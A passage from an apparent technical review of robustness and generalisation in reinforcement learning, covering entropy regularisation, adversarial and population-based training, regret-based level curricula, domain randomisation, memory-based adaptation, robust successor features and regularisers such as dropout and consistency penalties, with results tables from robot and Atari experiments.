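Entropy can also protect against changed physics, but under stricter conditions. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) proved that entropy training gives a lower limit on the worst-case return if the agent trains on a more pessimistic reward, based on the logarithm of the original one. The guarantee applies to the original reward, not the pessimistic one. The pessimistic reward also includes a term for the environment's randomness, which can be hard to estimate.

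The uncertainty set in this proof has a budget for making likely transitions less likely. The budget allows large changes in a few states or small changes in many. It is at least the episode length times the policy's average entropy, so a more random policy has a larger set.

Eysenbach and Levine tested this on a simulated robot arm that puts a peg into a hole, and searched for the most harmful way to move the hole. When the hole moved slightly, the standard and entropy-trained agents both succeeded nearly every time. When it moved 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the entropy-trained agent succeeded, and when it moved further, both failed. The standard agent always took the same route to the hole, while the entropy-trained agent had learned many routes.

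An earlier manuscript, *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019), proves that for any set of reward functions, there is some reward on which entropy training produces the most robust policy. This theorem sounds more general, but its proof builds that reward from the robust policy itself, so finding the reward requires solving the robust problem first.

A regulariser should therefore help in a new environment when the change lies inside its uncertainty set. Even then, the theory guarantees only a minimum return, and a standard agent may do better. Outside the set, the regulariser may still help, but the theory gives no reason to expect it. This helps explain why penalties on tiny pixel changes did not protect Atari agents from a much brighter screen.

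### Training against an opponent

Listing every way a complex robot's surroundings could change is impractical. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) instead treats any difference between training and deployment as an extra force on the robot. Higher friction, for instance, is like a force at the foot that opposes its movement. The method, RARL, trains a second agent to apply the forces that most reduce the first agent's return.

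The robot trains for some iterations against a fixed opponent, then the opponent trains against a fixed robot, and the two keep alternating. The opponent's reward is the negative of the robot's. The opponent learned sensible attacks. It pushed a pole on a cart further over when the pole was already tilting, and it pushed upwards when a one-legged robot landed, to reduce the foot's grip.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 agents per task with each method. With no opponent and unchanged physics, the best agents scored:

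| Task | Standard training | RARL |
|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker2d | 5,418 | 5,854 |

RARL raised the clean score by 7% on HalfCheetah and 8% on Walker2d, and lowered it by about 1% on Swimmer and Hopper. The average over all 50 agents was higher with RARL on all four of the harder tasks. These results suggest that preparing for the worst doesn't always lower performance in the original environment. One likely reason for the gains is that training on these tasks is unreliable. Only a small fraction of standard runs on Walker2d lead to stable walking, and an opponent that keeps pushing the robot towards a fall gives it more practice at recovering. RARL uses extra simulated experience to train the opponent, so the comparison doesn't show that it is more efficient.

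The agents also coped better with changes they had not trained on. Pinto and colleagues trained them with normal mass and friction, then tested them with both varied. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, RARL scored higher for most combinations of the two. The opponent had never changed the mass or friction, so these results support the idea that forces can stand in for other physical changes.

### Several opponents instead of one

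A robot can also learn to beat only one opponent. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that walks east while its opponent blows wind from the north or the south. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may become unstable when the wind stops. Adding random variation to the wind doesn't solve this, because gusts from both sides cancel out on average, so the robot never has to prepare for a strong, steady wind from an unknown side.

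The RAP method trains several opponents at once and picks one at random for each episode. Each opponent adds its own command to the robot's, up to a quarter of the robot's maximum command. If the robot learns to lean north, another opponent can earn more reward by pushing from the south.

Vinitsky and colleagues first checked whether agents could handle opponents from other training runs. Agents trained against one opponent did well against that opponent but very badly against those from other runs, while agents trained against three did well against nearly all of them. A high score against the training opponent is therefore weak evidence of robustness, even to the same kind of attack.

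The researchers then removed the opponents and changed the physics. In the "range" tests, they varied the mass of the torso and the friction of the whole body. In the held-out tests, they gave some body parts high friction and others low friction. They compared RAP with domain randomisation, which trained directly on the mass and friction values from the range tests. The table gives average returns over ten training runs:

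| Robot and test | Standard | One opponent | Three | Five | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, range | 1,182 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 | 2,662 |
| Hopper, held-out | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| HalfCheetah, range | 5,659 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 | 3,864 |
| HalfCheetah, held-out | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant, range | 6,336 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 | 6,743 |
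| Ant, held-out | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

On the held-out tests, agents trained against three opponents outperformed those trained against one by 75% on Hopper, 7% on HalfCheetah and 2% on Ant. The Hopper result is strong, but the Ant difference is too small to mean much, and training against five opponents did no better on Ant than training against one. Every method that used opponents beat standard training, so training against the worst case did not reduce generalisation to these new physical conditions.

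Vinitsky and colleagues conclude that a single opponent can make an agent less robust, though their evidence is thin. Training against one opponent lowered the Hopper range score by 7% but nearly doubled the held-out score. They suggest that RARL's better results with one opponent may come from where it applies the forces.

Domain randomisation had the highest scores on Hopper and Ant, but on HalfCheetah it scored about a third lower than standard training. The randomised agent had learned to walk well at low friction and badly elsewhere. Training had failed to find the best policy by its own objective, since the standard agent had a much higher average score over the conditions on which the randomised agent trained. The failure therefore can't be explained by the use of an average, which can hide poor performance in some conditions. When the researchers changed the friction range from 0.1–0.9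 to 0.5–1.5, domain randomisation became the best method. Training against opponents was less sensitive to the range, which is useful when designers don't know how the environment will change.

### Levels chosen by regret

When designers can generate new environments, such as mazes or racetracks, they can choose the ones that the agent can learn the most from. If an opponent generates the environments and is rewarded only when the agent fails, it would tend to build impossible ones. Rewarding the opponent for regret, which is the difference between the best possible return and the agent's return, avoids this because regret is zero in an impossible environment.

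The best possible return on a new level is usually unknown, so methods estimate regret from the agent's prediction errors. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) describes a common estimate from prioritised level replay (PLR). At each step, it adds up the agent's later prediction errors, giving less weight to more distant ones. It counts the total as zero unless the agent did better than expected, then averages the results over the episode. A level where the agent expects 2 points and earns 10 gets a high score and returns often in training, while one where it expects 10 and earns 2 scores low.

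This estimate can miss the most important failures. In the ten-floor example, policy A always scores 0 on the tenth floor. Once it has learned to expect that score, its prediction error there is zero, so the estimated regret is also zero, even though the true regret is 40. Training may then drop the tenth floor, where the agent most needs practice.

Liu and Chen reduce this risk by ordering the levels. Their method, PATH, starts with easy levels and makes each one slightly harder, for example by adding an obstacle, once the agent's average return passes a threshold. The agent then meets a hard level only after learning a similar, easier one, when it has some chance of success. PATH first follows random sequences of levels and later concentrates on those with high estimated regret.

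Liu and Chen compared PATH with domain randomisation, PLR and ACCEL, which edits levels soon after the agent has played them. They report that PATH agents generalised substantially better than agents trained with any of the other three methods in tests on small grid worlds and a two-legged walker. Domain randomisation also trains on varied levels, so the gain over it comes from the choice and order of levels rather than from variety alone.

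In two-player games, a level's difficulty also depends on the opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MAESTRO, which keeps a population of past opponents and a separate list of high-regret levels for each. It trains the agent on the pairs of opponent and level with the highest estimated regret. As training went on, the laser-tag mazes gained more walls and the racetracks gained sharper turns. Samvelyan tested the agents on human-designed laser-tag levels and copies of Formula 1 tracks, all new to the agents, and reports that MAESTRO made agents more robust and more general.

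These methods change what the agent trains on but not its loss, so their success is not evidence against Korkmaz's claim about penalties. Their success does show that robustness and generalisation can improve together when training includes more of the situations an agent might meet. Regret also discourages the excessive caution of policy B, whose largest regret comes from the nine easy floors.

### The cost of preparing for too much

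A larger uncertainty set covers more possible changes, but it may make the agent perform worse in ordinary conditions. Pinto and colleagues warn that very strong forces make learning unstable and that a strong enough opponent can stop the robot from ever succeeding. They don't report how the scores changed as the forces grew.

Robust Gymnasium, a collection of test tasks from 2025, has not settled this either. Gu and colleagues found that OMPO, a recent method for changing environments, did significantly worse on Ant when gravity and wind varied, and on Hopper when torso and foot lengths varied. In two robot-arm tasks, a method called RSC earned more stable rewards than two other robust methods. One safety-constrained algorithm did better with disturbances than without them. These experiments applied disturbances during both training and testing, so they measure how well an agent learns in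 a changing environment rather than how it handles a change it didn't encounter in training. They also don't compare the same robust method across uncertainty sets of different sizes.

Eysenbach and Levine came closer to measuring how much performance an agent loses by training against a larger uncertainty set. They trained agents with different amounts of entropy to push a puck, then moved the puck partway through the episode. Only the agent with the most entropy coped with large movements, but all the agents did well when the puck stayed in place, so a larger uncertainty set had no obvious drawback in that task.

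The Atari results of Wu and Vorobeychik suggest that the loss in performance can be modest even when the set of changes is much larger. Without an attack, their most robust BankHeist agent scored only 10% less than the RADIAL agent, which was trained against much smaller changes, though the two agents also differ in other parts of their training. To measure this loss properly, researchers would need to train the same robot against opponents of several strengths, then test every version under normal physics, under changes the opponent could imitate and under changes it could not.

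## One fixed behaviour, or working out which environment this is

Half of a group of robots have motors wired backwards, and a robot's current state does not reveal which kind it has. On each of 20 steps, a robot can drive forward, drive in reverse or wait. The reward is 1 for moving towards the goal, −1 for moving away and 0.2 for waiting.

A policy without memory cannot use what happened on earlier steps. If it always drives forward, it earns 20 with a normal motor and −20 with a reversed one. If it always waits, it earns 4 with either motor. A policy with memory can drive forward once, check which way the robot moved, and then use whichever command works. It earns 20 if the motor is normal and 18 if it is reversed.

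| Policy | Average return | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|
| Always drive forward | 0 | −20 |
| Always wait | 4 | 4 |
| Test once, then use the result | 19 | 18 |

The best policy by both measures is to wait if the agent has no memory and to test if it has memory. A worst-case objective therefore doesn't always lead to caution. The robot on the ten floors was cautious partly because its designers could only choose between two fixed ways of walking.

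Robustness training can still remove this advantage if it stops the policy from responding to the test. Suppose the right command moves the robot 5 cm towards the goal, the wrong one moves it 5 cm away, and a local-invariance penalty covers errors of up to ε in the position reading. When ε is 1 cm, the two results are easy to tell apart. Once ε reaches 5 cm, either result could look like no movement, so a policy that fully satisfies the penalty must act the same way after both. The best it can do is wait, and its average return falls from 19 to 4.

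The penalty is more likely to make the agent ignore faint evidence about its environment. A slippery floor may reduce the robot's movement by only a few millimetres per step, but an agent with memory can add up that lost movement over many steps. If the penalty covers errors of that size at every step, the agent has to ignore the accumulated loss as well.

Testing can also be dangerous. If a wrong first move sends the robot into a wall and reduces the return by 20 instead of 1, testing earns either 20 or −1. The average of 9.5 is still better than waiting, but the lowest return is worse, so a worst-case objective would make even an agent with memory wait.

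### Training for physics the agent cannot see

*Domain randomisation* trains an agent in many randomly varied versions of a simulator. It looks for the policy π with the highest average return:

average over μ of the return of π in the simulator with settings μ

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a robot arm in simulation to push a puck to a target. They randomised 95 parameters, including the mass of each part of the arm, the friction of the puck and the height of the table. The arm could then push a real puck without any training on real hardware.

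Domain randomisation determines which environments the agent trains in, but not whether the policy can tell them apart. *Contextual reinforcement learning* makes this distinction explicit. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (Biedenkapp, 2026) calls a policy *context-oblivious* if it receives only the state, and *context-aware* if it also receives the settings that define the environment. In the paper's example, the context and the action are each 0 or 1, and the agent earns a reward only if they differ, so an agent that doesn't know the context can only guess.

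Biedenkapp argues that domain randomisation produces behaviour that works on average but is often suboptimal in any one environment, and that worst-case training lowers average performance further. Both criticisms apply to context-oblivious policies. In the motor example, domain randomisation would produce the waiting policy in an agent without memory and the testing policy in an agent with memory.

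A real robot has to infer its own friction because it cannot look it up. One approach, explicit estimation, uses a network to predict settings such as mass and friction from recent states and actions, and gives the prediction to the policy as an extra input. *TAM* (2026), a paper on robot arms, gives the systems UPOSI and RMA as representative examples of this kind of online inference. Peng and colleagues object that explicit estimation requires designers to choose the relevant settings in advance, which is difficult for a complex system.

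Peng and colleagues instead used a *recurrent* policy, whose network carries an internal memory from one step to the next. Training shapes what this memory holds, so the designers don't have to list the settings that matter. During training, a second network that estimated action values did receive the true settings, which are known in a simulator. They report that policies with memory coped with more variation in training than memoryless ones and generalised better to the real arm.

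In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) extend this memory over several episodes in the same environment. At each step, the network receives the state, the previous action and reward, and a signal that marks the end of an episode. Ordinary reinforcement learning changes the network's weights slowly, over many environments, while the memory changes quickly, within a single environment. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the method in terms of these two speeds. Because training maximises the total reward over all the episodes, the agent can gain more reward by spending the early steps finding out how the environment works.

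Duan and colleagues tested RL² on sets of slot machines with unknown payout rates. With 10 machines and 100 pulls, it won 83.5 times on average. Random play won 49.9 times, and the Gittins index, a strategy that is optimal for a closely related problem, won 82.8 times. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, RL² won 438.9 times and the Gittins index 463.7. When the researchers trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins strategy, it did as well as that strategy, so the network could represent a better strategy than the one reinforcement learning had found.

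### What a limited set of training levels leaves unknown

An agent with a hidden motor fault needs to test for it. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue that agents face a similar problem even when they can see everything they need. For example, a robotic zookeeper has to find the otters in a zoo. It can read a map that shows exactly where they are, or look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time. The robot can learn to read every training zoo's map perfectly, so standard training teaches it to rely on the map. If it then misreads more than 5% of new maps, it would have done better to look through the windows, even though that was never the best choice in training.

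The map contains the answer, but the robot has seen too few maps to be sure how to read a new one. Ghosh and colleagues model this uncertainty as an *epistemic POMDP* (a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent cannot see the whole state). Each test episode begins with a random draw from all the environments consistent with the agent's training experience. The agent does not see which environment was drawn, but it gets clues during the episode. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy's expected return in this model equals its expected return at test time if the model starts from the right probabilities. The best policy generally uses memory.

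The problem appears in a game in which the agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses its label until it is right, losing 1 point for each wrong guess. A standard Q-learning agent makes the same guess every time it sees a given picture. This does no harm on training pictures, because the first guess is right. On a new picture, the agent may repeat a wrong answer until the episode ends.

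Suppose that, given what the agent has learned, a new picture is a shirt with probability 9/14, a coat with probability 4/14 and a dress with probability 1/14. Suppose also that the episode stops after 20 guesses. Ghosh and colleagues show that the best memoryless policy guesses at random in proportion to the square roots of these probabilities, here 3:2:1. The best policy with memory tries the labels in order of probability and never repeats one.

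| Policy | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always guess "shirt" | 7.1 |
| Guess at random in the ratio 3:2:1 | 1.6 |
| Try shirt, coat, dress | 0.43 |
| Try shirt, dress, coat | 0.64 |

The last row bears on Korkmaz's argument. An agent that works by elimination needs its second and third choices in the right order. If robustness training scrambles that order, the agent makes about 50% more mistakes on new pictures, even though its first choice is unchanged. The Atari agents in her experiments do not work by elimination, but for an agent that does, ranking the lower actions wrongly would directly reduce zero-shot generalisation.

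Ghosh and colleagues also prove that general-purpose randomness, such as an entropy bonus, can fail badly at test time. The right amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the agent is. An agent should walk straight to the exit of a maze it knows, but it may need to explore an unfamiliar one. A regulariser that encourages the same amount of randomness everywhere cannot produce both behaviours. The proof shows that such failures can happen, but not how often they do. They also suggest that methods which add noise to states or actions may generalise well in practice because the noise hides information from the agent during training.

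LEEP trains four policies on overlapping random samples of the training levels. It penalises each policy for differing from a combined policy, which gives weight to any action that at least one of the four favours. The policies tend to agree on levels they have all learned and can disagree elsewhere, so the combined policy is more random where the agent is less certain.

On unseen Procgen levels, LEEP beat PPO in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it in BigFish. With only 50 training levels in Maze, training lowered PPO's score on unseen levels below that of the untrained policy, while LEEP avoided this decline. An ensemble without the penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP, so the penalty contributed to the gain. The penalty is a regulariser that improves generalisation, though it penalises disagreement between policies instead of sensitivity to small input changes. The theory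 behind LEEP covers only memoryless policies, so these results support the case for uncertainty-dependent randomness more than the case for memory.

### EPOpt and RL² against standard training

In 2018, researchers compared a robust method and an adaptive method with standard training. The robust method was EPOpt (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016), which runs the agent in many randomly varied simulators and updates the policy only on the episodes with the lowest returns, such as the worst tenth. In the original tests on Hopper, agents trained with a single torso mass fell over when the mass changed even slightly. The EPOpt agent stayed upright across the whole range of masses and lost almost no performance at any of them.

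EPOpt also has an adaptive stage, which uses data from the target environment to revise the distribution of simulators before training again. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) tested only the worst-case stage and used RL² as their adaptive method.

Their six simulated tasks were balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), driving a car up a hill (MountainCar), swinging up a two-part pendulum (Acrobot), holding a pendulum upright (Pendulum), and making the HalfCheetah and Hopper robots walk. Each task had three versions. The *fixed* version used default physics settings, the *random* version used settings sampled from a range around the defaults, and the *extreme* version used settings sampled from just outside that range. For HalfCheetah, joint friction was 0.8 in the fixed version, between 0.5 and 1.1 in the random version, and either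 between 0.2 and 0.5 or between 1.1 and 1.4 in the extreme version.

The researchers combined each method with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, which both learn action probabilities. They tried each combination with a *feed-forward* network, which has no memory, and a recurrent one, except for RL², which needs the recurrent network. They trained every agent for 15,000 episodes, then measured how often it reached a goal, such as walking 20 metres. They repeated the experiment five times.

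They summarised the results in three scores. *Default* is the success rate after training and testing on the fixed version, and *interpolation* is the rate after training and testing on the random version. *Extrapolation* combines three tests: from fixed to random, from fixed to extreme and from random to extreme. It is the cube root of the three success rates multiplied together, so failing one test completely gives a score of zero. The averages over the six tasks, in per cent, were:

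| Method | Network | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | Feed-forward | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| A2C | Recurrent | 81.3 | 72.2 | 60.8 |
| PPO | Feed-forward | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| PPO | Recurrent | 26.5 | 41.0 | 21.6 |
| EPOpt with A2C | Feed-forward | 2.5 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| EPOpt with A2C | Recurrent | 9.9 | 20.9 | 5.4 |
| EPOpt with PPO | Feed-forward | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |
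| EPOpt with PPO | Recurrent | 5.5 | 15.4 | 10.0 |
| RL² with A2C | Recurrent | 45.8 | 46.3 | 33.5 |
| RL² with PPO | Recurrent | 22.2 | 29.9 | 21.4 |

Packer and colleagues concluded that standard algorithms generalise better than the specialised methods. This is true of most combinations, and standard A2C has the highest extrapolation score. But EPOpt with PPO and a feed-forward network has the highest default and interpolation scores in the table, and its interpolation score is almost 15 points above that of PPO alone.

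EPOpt's gains came from the three tasks with continuous actions. On Hopper, it raised PPO's interpolation score from 39.7 to 80.8 and its extrapolation score from 10.4 to 21.4. On HalfCheetah, the extrapolation score rose from 38.5 to 53.4. On the three tasks with discrete actions, EPOpt generally did no better than PPO, and on CartPole the extrapolation score fell from 86.2 to 73.6.

Much of EPOpt's apparent gain in extrapolation comes from Pendulum, the third continuous task, which plain PPO never learned in the fixed version. Without Pendulum, EPOpt's average lead over PPO falls from 10.9 points to 2.1 in extrapolation but is still 8.4 in interpolation.

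The other EPOpt agents mostly failed even in the fixed version, which suggests a training problem more than a drawback of robustness. EPOpt collects a batch of 100 episodes before each update, so 15,000 episodes allow only 150 rounds, and in the last 50 it learns from only a tenth of the episodes. Without EPOpt, A2C updates after every 5 to 15 steps. PPO usually makes several passes over each batch, which may be why it did better with so few rounds.

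RL² also struggled to learn the fixed tasks. Its one clear success was with A2C on Pendulum, where it scored 99.8 in interpolation and 81.8 in extrapolation, but feed-forward A2C scored 99.9 and 90.3. Giving RL² more episodes to adapt usually lowered its scores. With A2C, its average interpolation score was 65.2 with one episode per environment, 46.3 with two and 41.1 with five.

These results are weaker evidence against adaptation than they appear. The standard recurrent agents also had memory within each episode, so they too could learn about their environment. Two of the three extrapolation tests used agents trained only on fixed physics, where RL² had no differences to detect and EPOpt had no harder environments to select. In the random version, "standard training" is domain randomisation, so the study shows that plain domain randomisation was hard to beat on small tasks with limited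 training.

Packer and colleagues' videos also show how a fixed policy may cope with variety. After training on random or extreme physics, HalfCheetah leaned forward and took shorter, stiffer steps, which made it slower but harder to knock over.

### Walking robots and adaptation after 2018

Later work on robots found that memory can help when the training environments vary enough. *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion* (2020) compared recurrent and feed-forward networks, with ten of each trained on randomised physics and ten of each on fixed physics. Without randomisation, the recurrent networks scored much higher than the feed-forward ones in the training simulator but about the same in reality, which the paper attributes to overfitting to the simulator. With randomisation, the recurrent networks performed best. If the physics never changes, a network's memory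 has nothing useful to detect, but it can still pick up quirks of the simulator.

A later study, *Learning Bipedal Walking for Humanoids with Current Feedback* (2023), found the opposite ranking. A feed-forward policy with randomised physics performed best in every test on the real robot. Adding recent observations to its input seemed to make no difference when the robot stepped in place. The researchers did not test their recurrent network on the robot because it might have been too slow for real-time control, so the study is stronger evidence against using a short history of observations than against memory in general.

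Papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly use adaptation to address the limits of domain randomisation. *Phys2Real* (2025), on handling objects, argues that randomised policies "often default to averaged behaviors" that sacrifice performance. Its policies receive estimates of physical settings and adjust to each object. *TAM* warns that broad randomisation can make behaviour more conservative or harder to learn. It leaves adaptation to a module outside the policy, which adjusts the forces at the joints so that the real robot responds more like the ideal one in the simulator.

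Two other systems continue to train the policy after deployment, so they are examples of transfer rather than adaptation within an episode. For *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), researchers recorded a two-legged robot moving under conditions outside its training range, such as a large change in load. They used the recordings to correct a learned model of the robot's physics, then trained the policy further inside that model. *Learning on the Fly* (2025) reports that a flying robot adapted to an unknown disturbance within 5 seconds of training and outperformed classical and learned controllers under large disturbances. This result measures the speed of retraining and gives little evidence of what a fixed set of weights can do.

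*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes a study of pushing tasks in which training on simulated and real data together worked better than training in simulation first and then fine-tuning on real data. The survey also describes automatic domain randomisation, which widens the range of each setting once the agent performs well enough within the current range, so a new agent doesn't face the full range of difficulty from the start.

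Adaptive policies also need the right variety in their training data. *Physical AI* points out that the data should include changes partway through a task, such as an added load or a foot that begins to slip. If a motor reverses after step 10, an agent that tests it once and never checks again earns −1 on average, less than the 4 it would get by waiting. An agent that keeps checking makes one extra mistake and earns 17. An agent trained only with unchanging motors has no reason to keep checking.

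### When both the rewards and the physics change

*Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, September 2026) reports a controlled comparison in a much simpler setting. Its agents have to handle new rewards and new physics together.

*Successor features* separate what an agent expects to happen from how much it is worth. In a simple version that ignores discounting, an agent following a policy might expect to take 5 more steps and have a 0.9 chance of reaching the exit. If each step carries a penalty of 0.02 and the exit is worth 1, the policy's value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the penalty rises to 0.1, the value falls to 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, which the agent can calculate without new training. But on a slippery floor, the same policy might take 8 steps and have only a 0.7 chance of success, so the stored expectations would be wrong.

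Robust successor features add a second set of weights for the physics. The action value becomes

Q = pᵀτw

where w describes the rewards, p describes the physics and τ is a table of expected outcomes that the network learns. Given a new w and p, the agent calculates the values under each policy in a library of earlier tasks and takes the action with the highest value. If the new physics differs from a library task's physics, the formula uses the new physics only for the first step and the old physics afterwards.

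Nikulski and colleagues prove a limit on how much return this can cost, compared with the best possible policy. If a task in the library has reward weights z, the limit is

2/(1 − γ) × [φ(‖w − z‖ + κ‖z‖/(1 − γ)) + γφ‖w‖κ\*/(1 − γ)² + ‖w‖ρ]

φ is the largest size of the reward features, and ρ is the network's approximation error. κ is an upper limit on the total difference, over all next states, between the next-state probabilities of the new task and those of the library task. The first two terms use the library task that gives the smallest sum. The third uses κ\*, the largest κ in the library, because any library task might determine the chosen action. Adding a very different environment to the library can therefore weaken the guarantee.

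The limit is 2,000κ when γ is 0.9, the library holds one task with the same rewards, there is no approximation error, and φ and ‖w‖ both equal 1. Returns then lie between −10 and 10, so no policy can fall more than 20 short of the best. The guarantee is therefore informative only if κ is below 0.01. For a robot that moves as intended 80% of the time and otherwise slips to either side, this means the 80% can change by less than half a percentage point. A difference of 0.01 in the reward weights would add only 0.2 to the limit. The theorem gives a much weaker guarantee for changed physics than for changed rewards, though actual losses may be far smaller than either limit.

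Nikulski and colleagues trained agents on a three-by-four grid, where the chance of moving as intended was either 65% or 95% and the penalty for each step was either 0.02 or 0.2. They then tested the agents on 620 combinations of the two settings, almost all of them new but nearly all within the training range. The agent with robust successor features chose the best action in 93.6% of states on average, compared with 86.7% for an older method that trained on the same data but could not represent the physics. The older method's value estimates were most accurate when the chance of moving as intended was slightly below 80%, near the average of the two training values, so it had learned a compromise between them.

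The advantage is modest, since 7 percentage points is less than one square on such a small grid. The agent also received the true settings, so the test measured whether it could use knowledge of its environment, not whether it could acquire it. "Robust" doesn't have its usual meaning here, because the method aims for good average performance over different kinds of physics and has no worst-case objective.

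A version trained with varied physics but a single step cost had the least accurate values of the four agents tested. Its average error was 0.263, compared with 0.063 for the full method. Yet it chose the best action in 91.3% of states, the second-highest rate. Inaccurate values therefore did not reliably lead to bad choices in new environments, which weakens the part of Korkmaz's argument that links distorted values to poor generalisation.

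In another test, the agent had to estimate the rewards and physics itself. Nikulski and colleagues report that it adapted quickly in all the new environments, while the older method adapted in only some. An agent learning from scratch barely improved in the 50 steps available.

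## Regularisers that raise scores on unseen levels

Some regularisers train an agent to ignore part of what it sees, which can greatly raise its scores in environments it has not encountered. Others have halved scores on particular games. Most results fit the rule that a regulariser helps when it trains the agent to ignore something that varies at test time and does not matter to the task. Some gains, especially under altered physics, need a different explanation.

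### CoinRun and scoring on separate levels

Regularisation was rare in deep reinforcement learning while researchers trained and scored agents on the same levels, because an agent that has memorised a level scores well on it. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced the game CoinRun to score agents on new levels. Without regularisation, an agent trained on 500 levels completed 99.2% of them but only 80.3% of new ones. Training on 4,000 levels raised completion of new levels to 95.9%, so adding levels works well where designers can generate them.

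Cobbe and colleagues then tried several regularisers on agents trained on 500 levels. A *weight penalty* adds the sum of the network's squared weights to the loss. *Dropout* switches off randomly chosen units during training, and a rate of 10% worked best. *Data augmentation* covered parts of each picture with randomly coloured rectangles. *Batch normalisation* rescales each layer's outputs using their average and spread in the current batch of data. All four improved generalisation, but combining the weight penalty, augmentation and batch normalisation was only slightly better than using one of them. They suggest that the methods address similar causes of poor generalisation.

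Adding randomness during training helped more than any of these regularisers. One method sometimes replaced the agent's choice with a random action, and another used a larger entropy bonus to make the policy more random. Both may have worked because a memorised sequence of moves fails once a random action interrupts it. However, these agents trained for twice as many steps as those with the weight penalty, and combining randomness with the other regularisers brought little success.

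The regularisers have ranked differently in different studies. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck* (2019) also tested batch normalisation on CoinRun, combined with a weight penalty and augmentation. This combination was the best in the earlier study but the worst of the methods compared in this one.

### Retraining agents on new versions of Atari games

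Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, measured both zero-shot generalisation and transfer. They used the alternative modes built into four Atari games, which change such things as the speed of the traffic or whether the player can see the targets. They trained DQN agents on each game's default mode for 50 million frames, either normally or with dropout and a weight penalty. They scored the agents on nine new variants, then trained them on each variant for another 50 million frames. The scores are averages over five runs:

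| Variant | Zero-shot, standard | Zero-shot, regularised | Retrained, standard | Retrained, regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, busier and faster traffic | 0.2 | 5.8 | 22.5 | 25.4 |
| Freeway, same traffic, harsher collisions | 0.1 | 4.4 | 17.4 | 25.4 |
| Freeway, cars that change speed | 15.8 | 20.6 | 31.4 | 32.2 |
| Hero, starting at level 5 | 82 | 117 | 497 | 4,105 |
| Hero, starting later still | 34 | 30 | 93 | 211 |
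| Breakout, hidden bricks | 43.4 | 31.0 | 69.1 | 96.1 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 259 | 456 | 926 | 1,034 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields and wider ship | 140 | 146 | 799 | 920 |
| Space Invaders, hidden aliens | 179 | 290 | 574 | 583 |

The zero-shot gains are less impressive than they look. On the first two Freeway variants, repeating the best action scores 5.0 and 4.2, so the regularised agents may have learned little more than to keep moving up. The researchers also chose the regularisation settings on Freeway, partly based on agents' scores on its variants.

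The retraining results are stronger. The regularised agents were ahead on all nine variants after 10 million frames and at the end of training. On six of the nine, they also beat agents trained for 100 million frames on the variant alone.

Yet their clean scores fell in every game, from 72.5 to 34.1 in Breakout, 9,034 to 6,506 in Hero, 31.4 to 25.9 in Freeway and 699 to 623 in Space Invaders. Regularisation made these agents worse at the game they trained on but better at learning its variants, so a lower clean score is not evidence of worse transfer. Dropout and weight penalties work differently from the local-invariance penalties that Korkmaz criticises, so this result does not show that agents trained with those penalties would also transfer well.

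An experiment by Farebrother and colleagues bears on the argument that the values of untaken actions help later learning. They replaced the last layer of the regularised networks, which produces the action values, before retraining them. Scores were lower than with the old layer on seven of the nine variants. On Freeway with busier traffic, the score was 4.9 instead of 25.4. The old action values therefore seem useful in a similar task, although in Freeway their main benefit may be a bias towards moving up, which brings the agent its first rewards sooner.

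### How a consistency penalty works

Dropout and weight penalties do not specify what an agent should ignore. A *consistency penalty* does, by penalising an agent that behaves differently when a chosen transformation alters the picture. Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, add one to PPO in a method called DrAC. The agent plays as usual. For each recorded picture s, training makes an altered copy f(s), such as a greyscale version, and runs both through the network. DrAC then maximises

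PPO objective − α × [KL(π(s), π(f(s))) + (V(s) − V(f(s)))²]

where π gives the action probabilities, V is the expected return from the state, and α sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose the agent can either jump or wait, and it jumps with probability 0.8 when it sees the original picture and 0.5 when it sees the greyscale copy. The KL term is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or 0.19. If the estimated returns are 7 and 6, the second term is 1. Training lowers the total by making the agent's outputs for the two pictures more similar. The agent learns which action is better from the original picture only.

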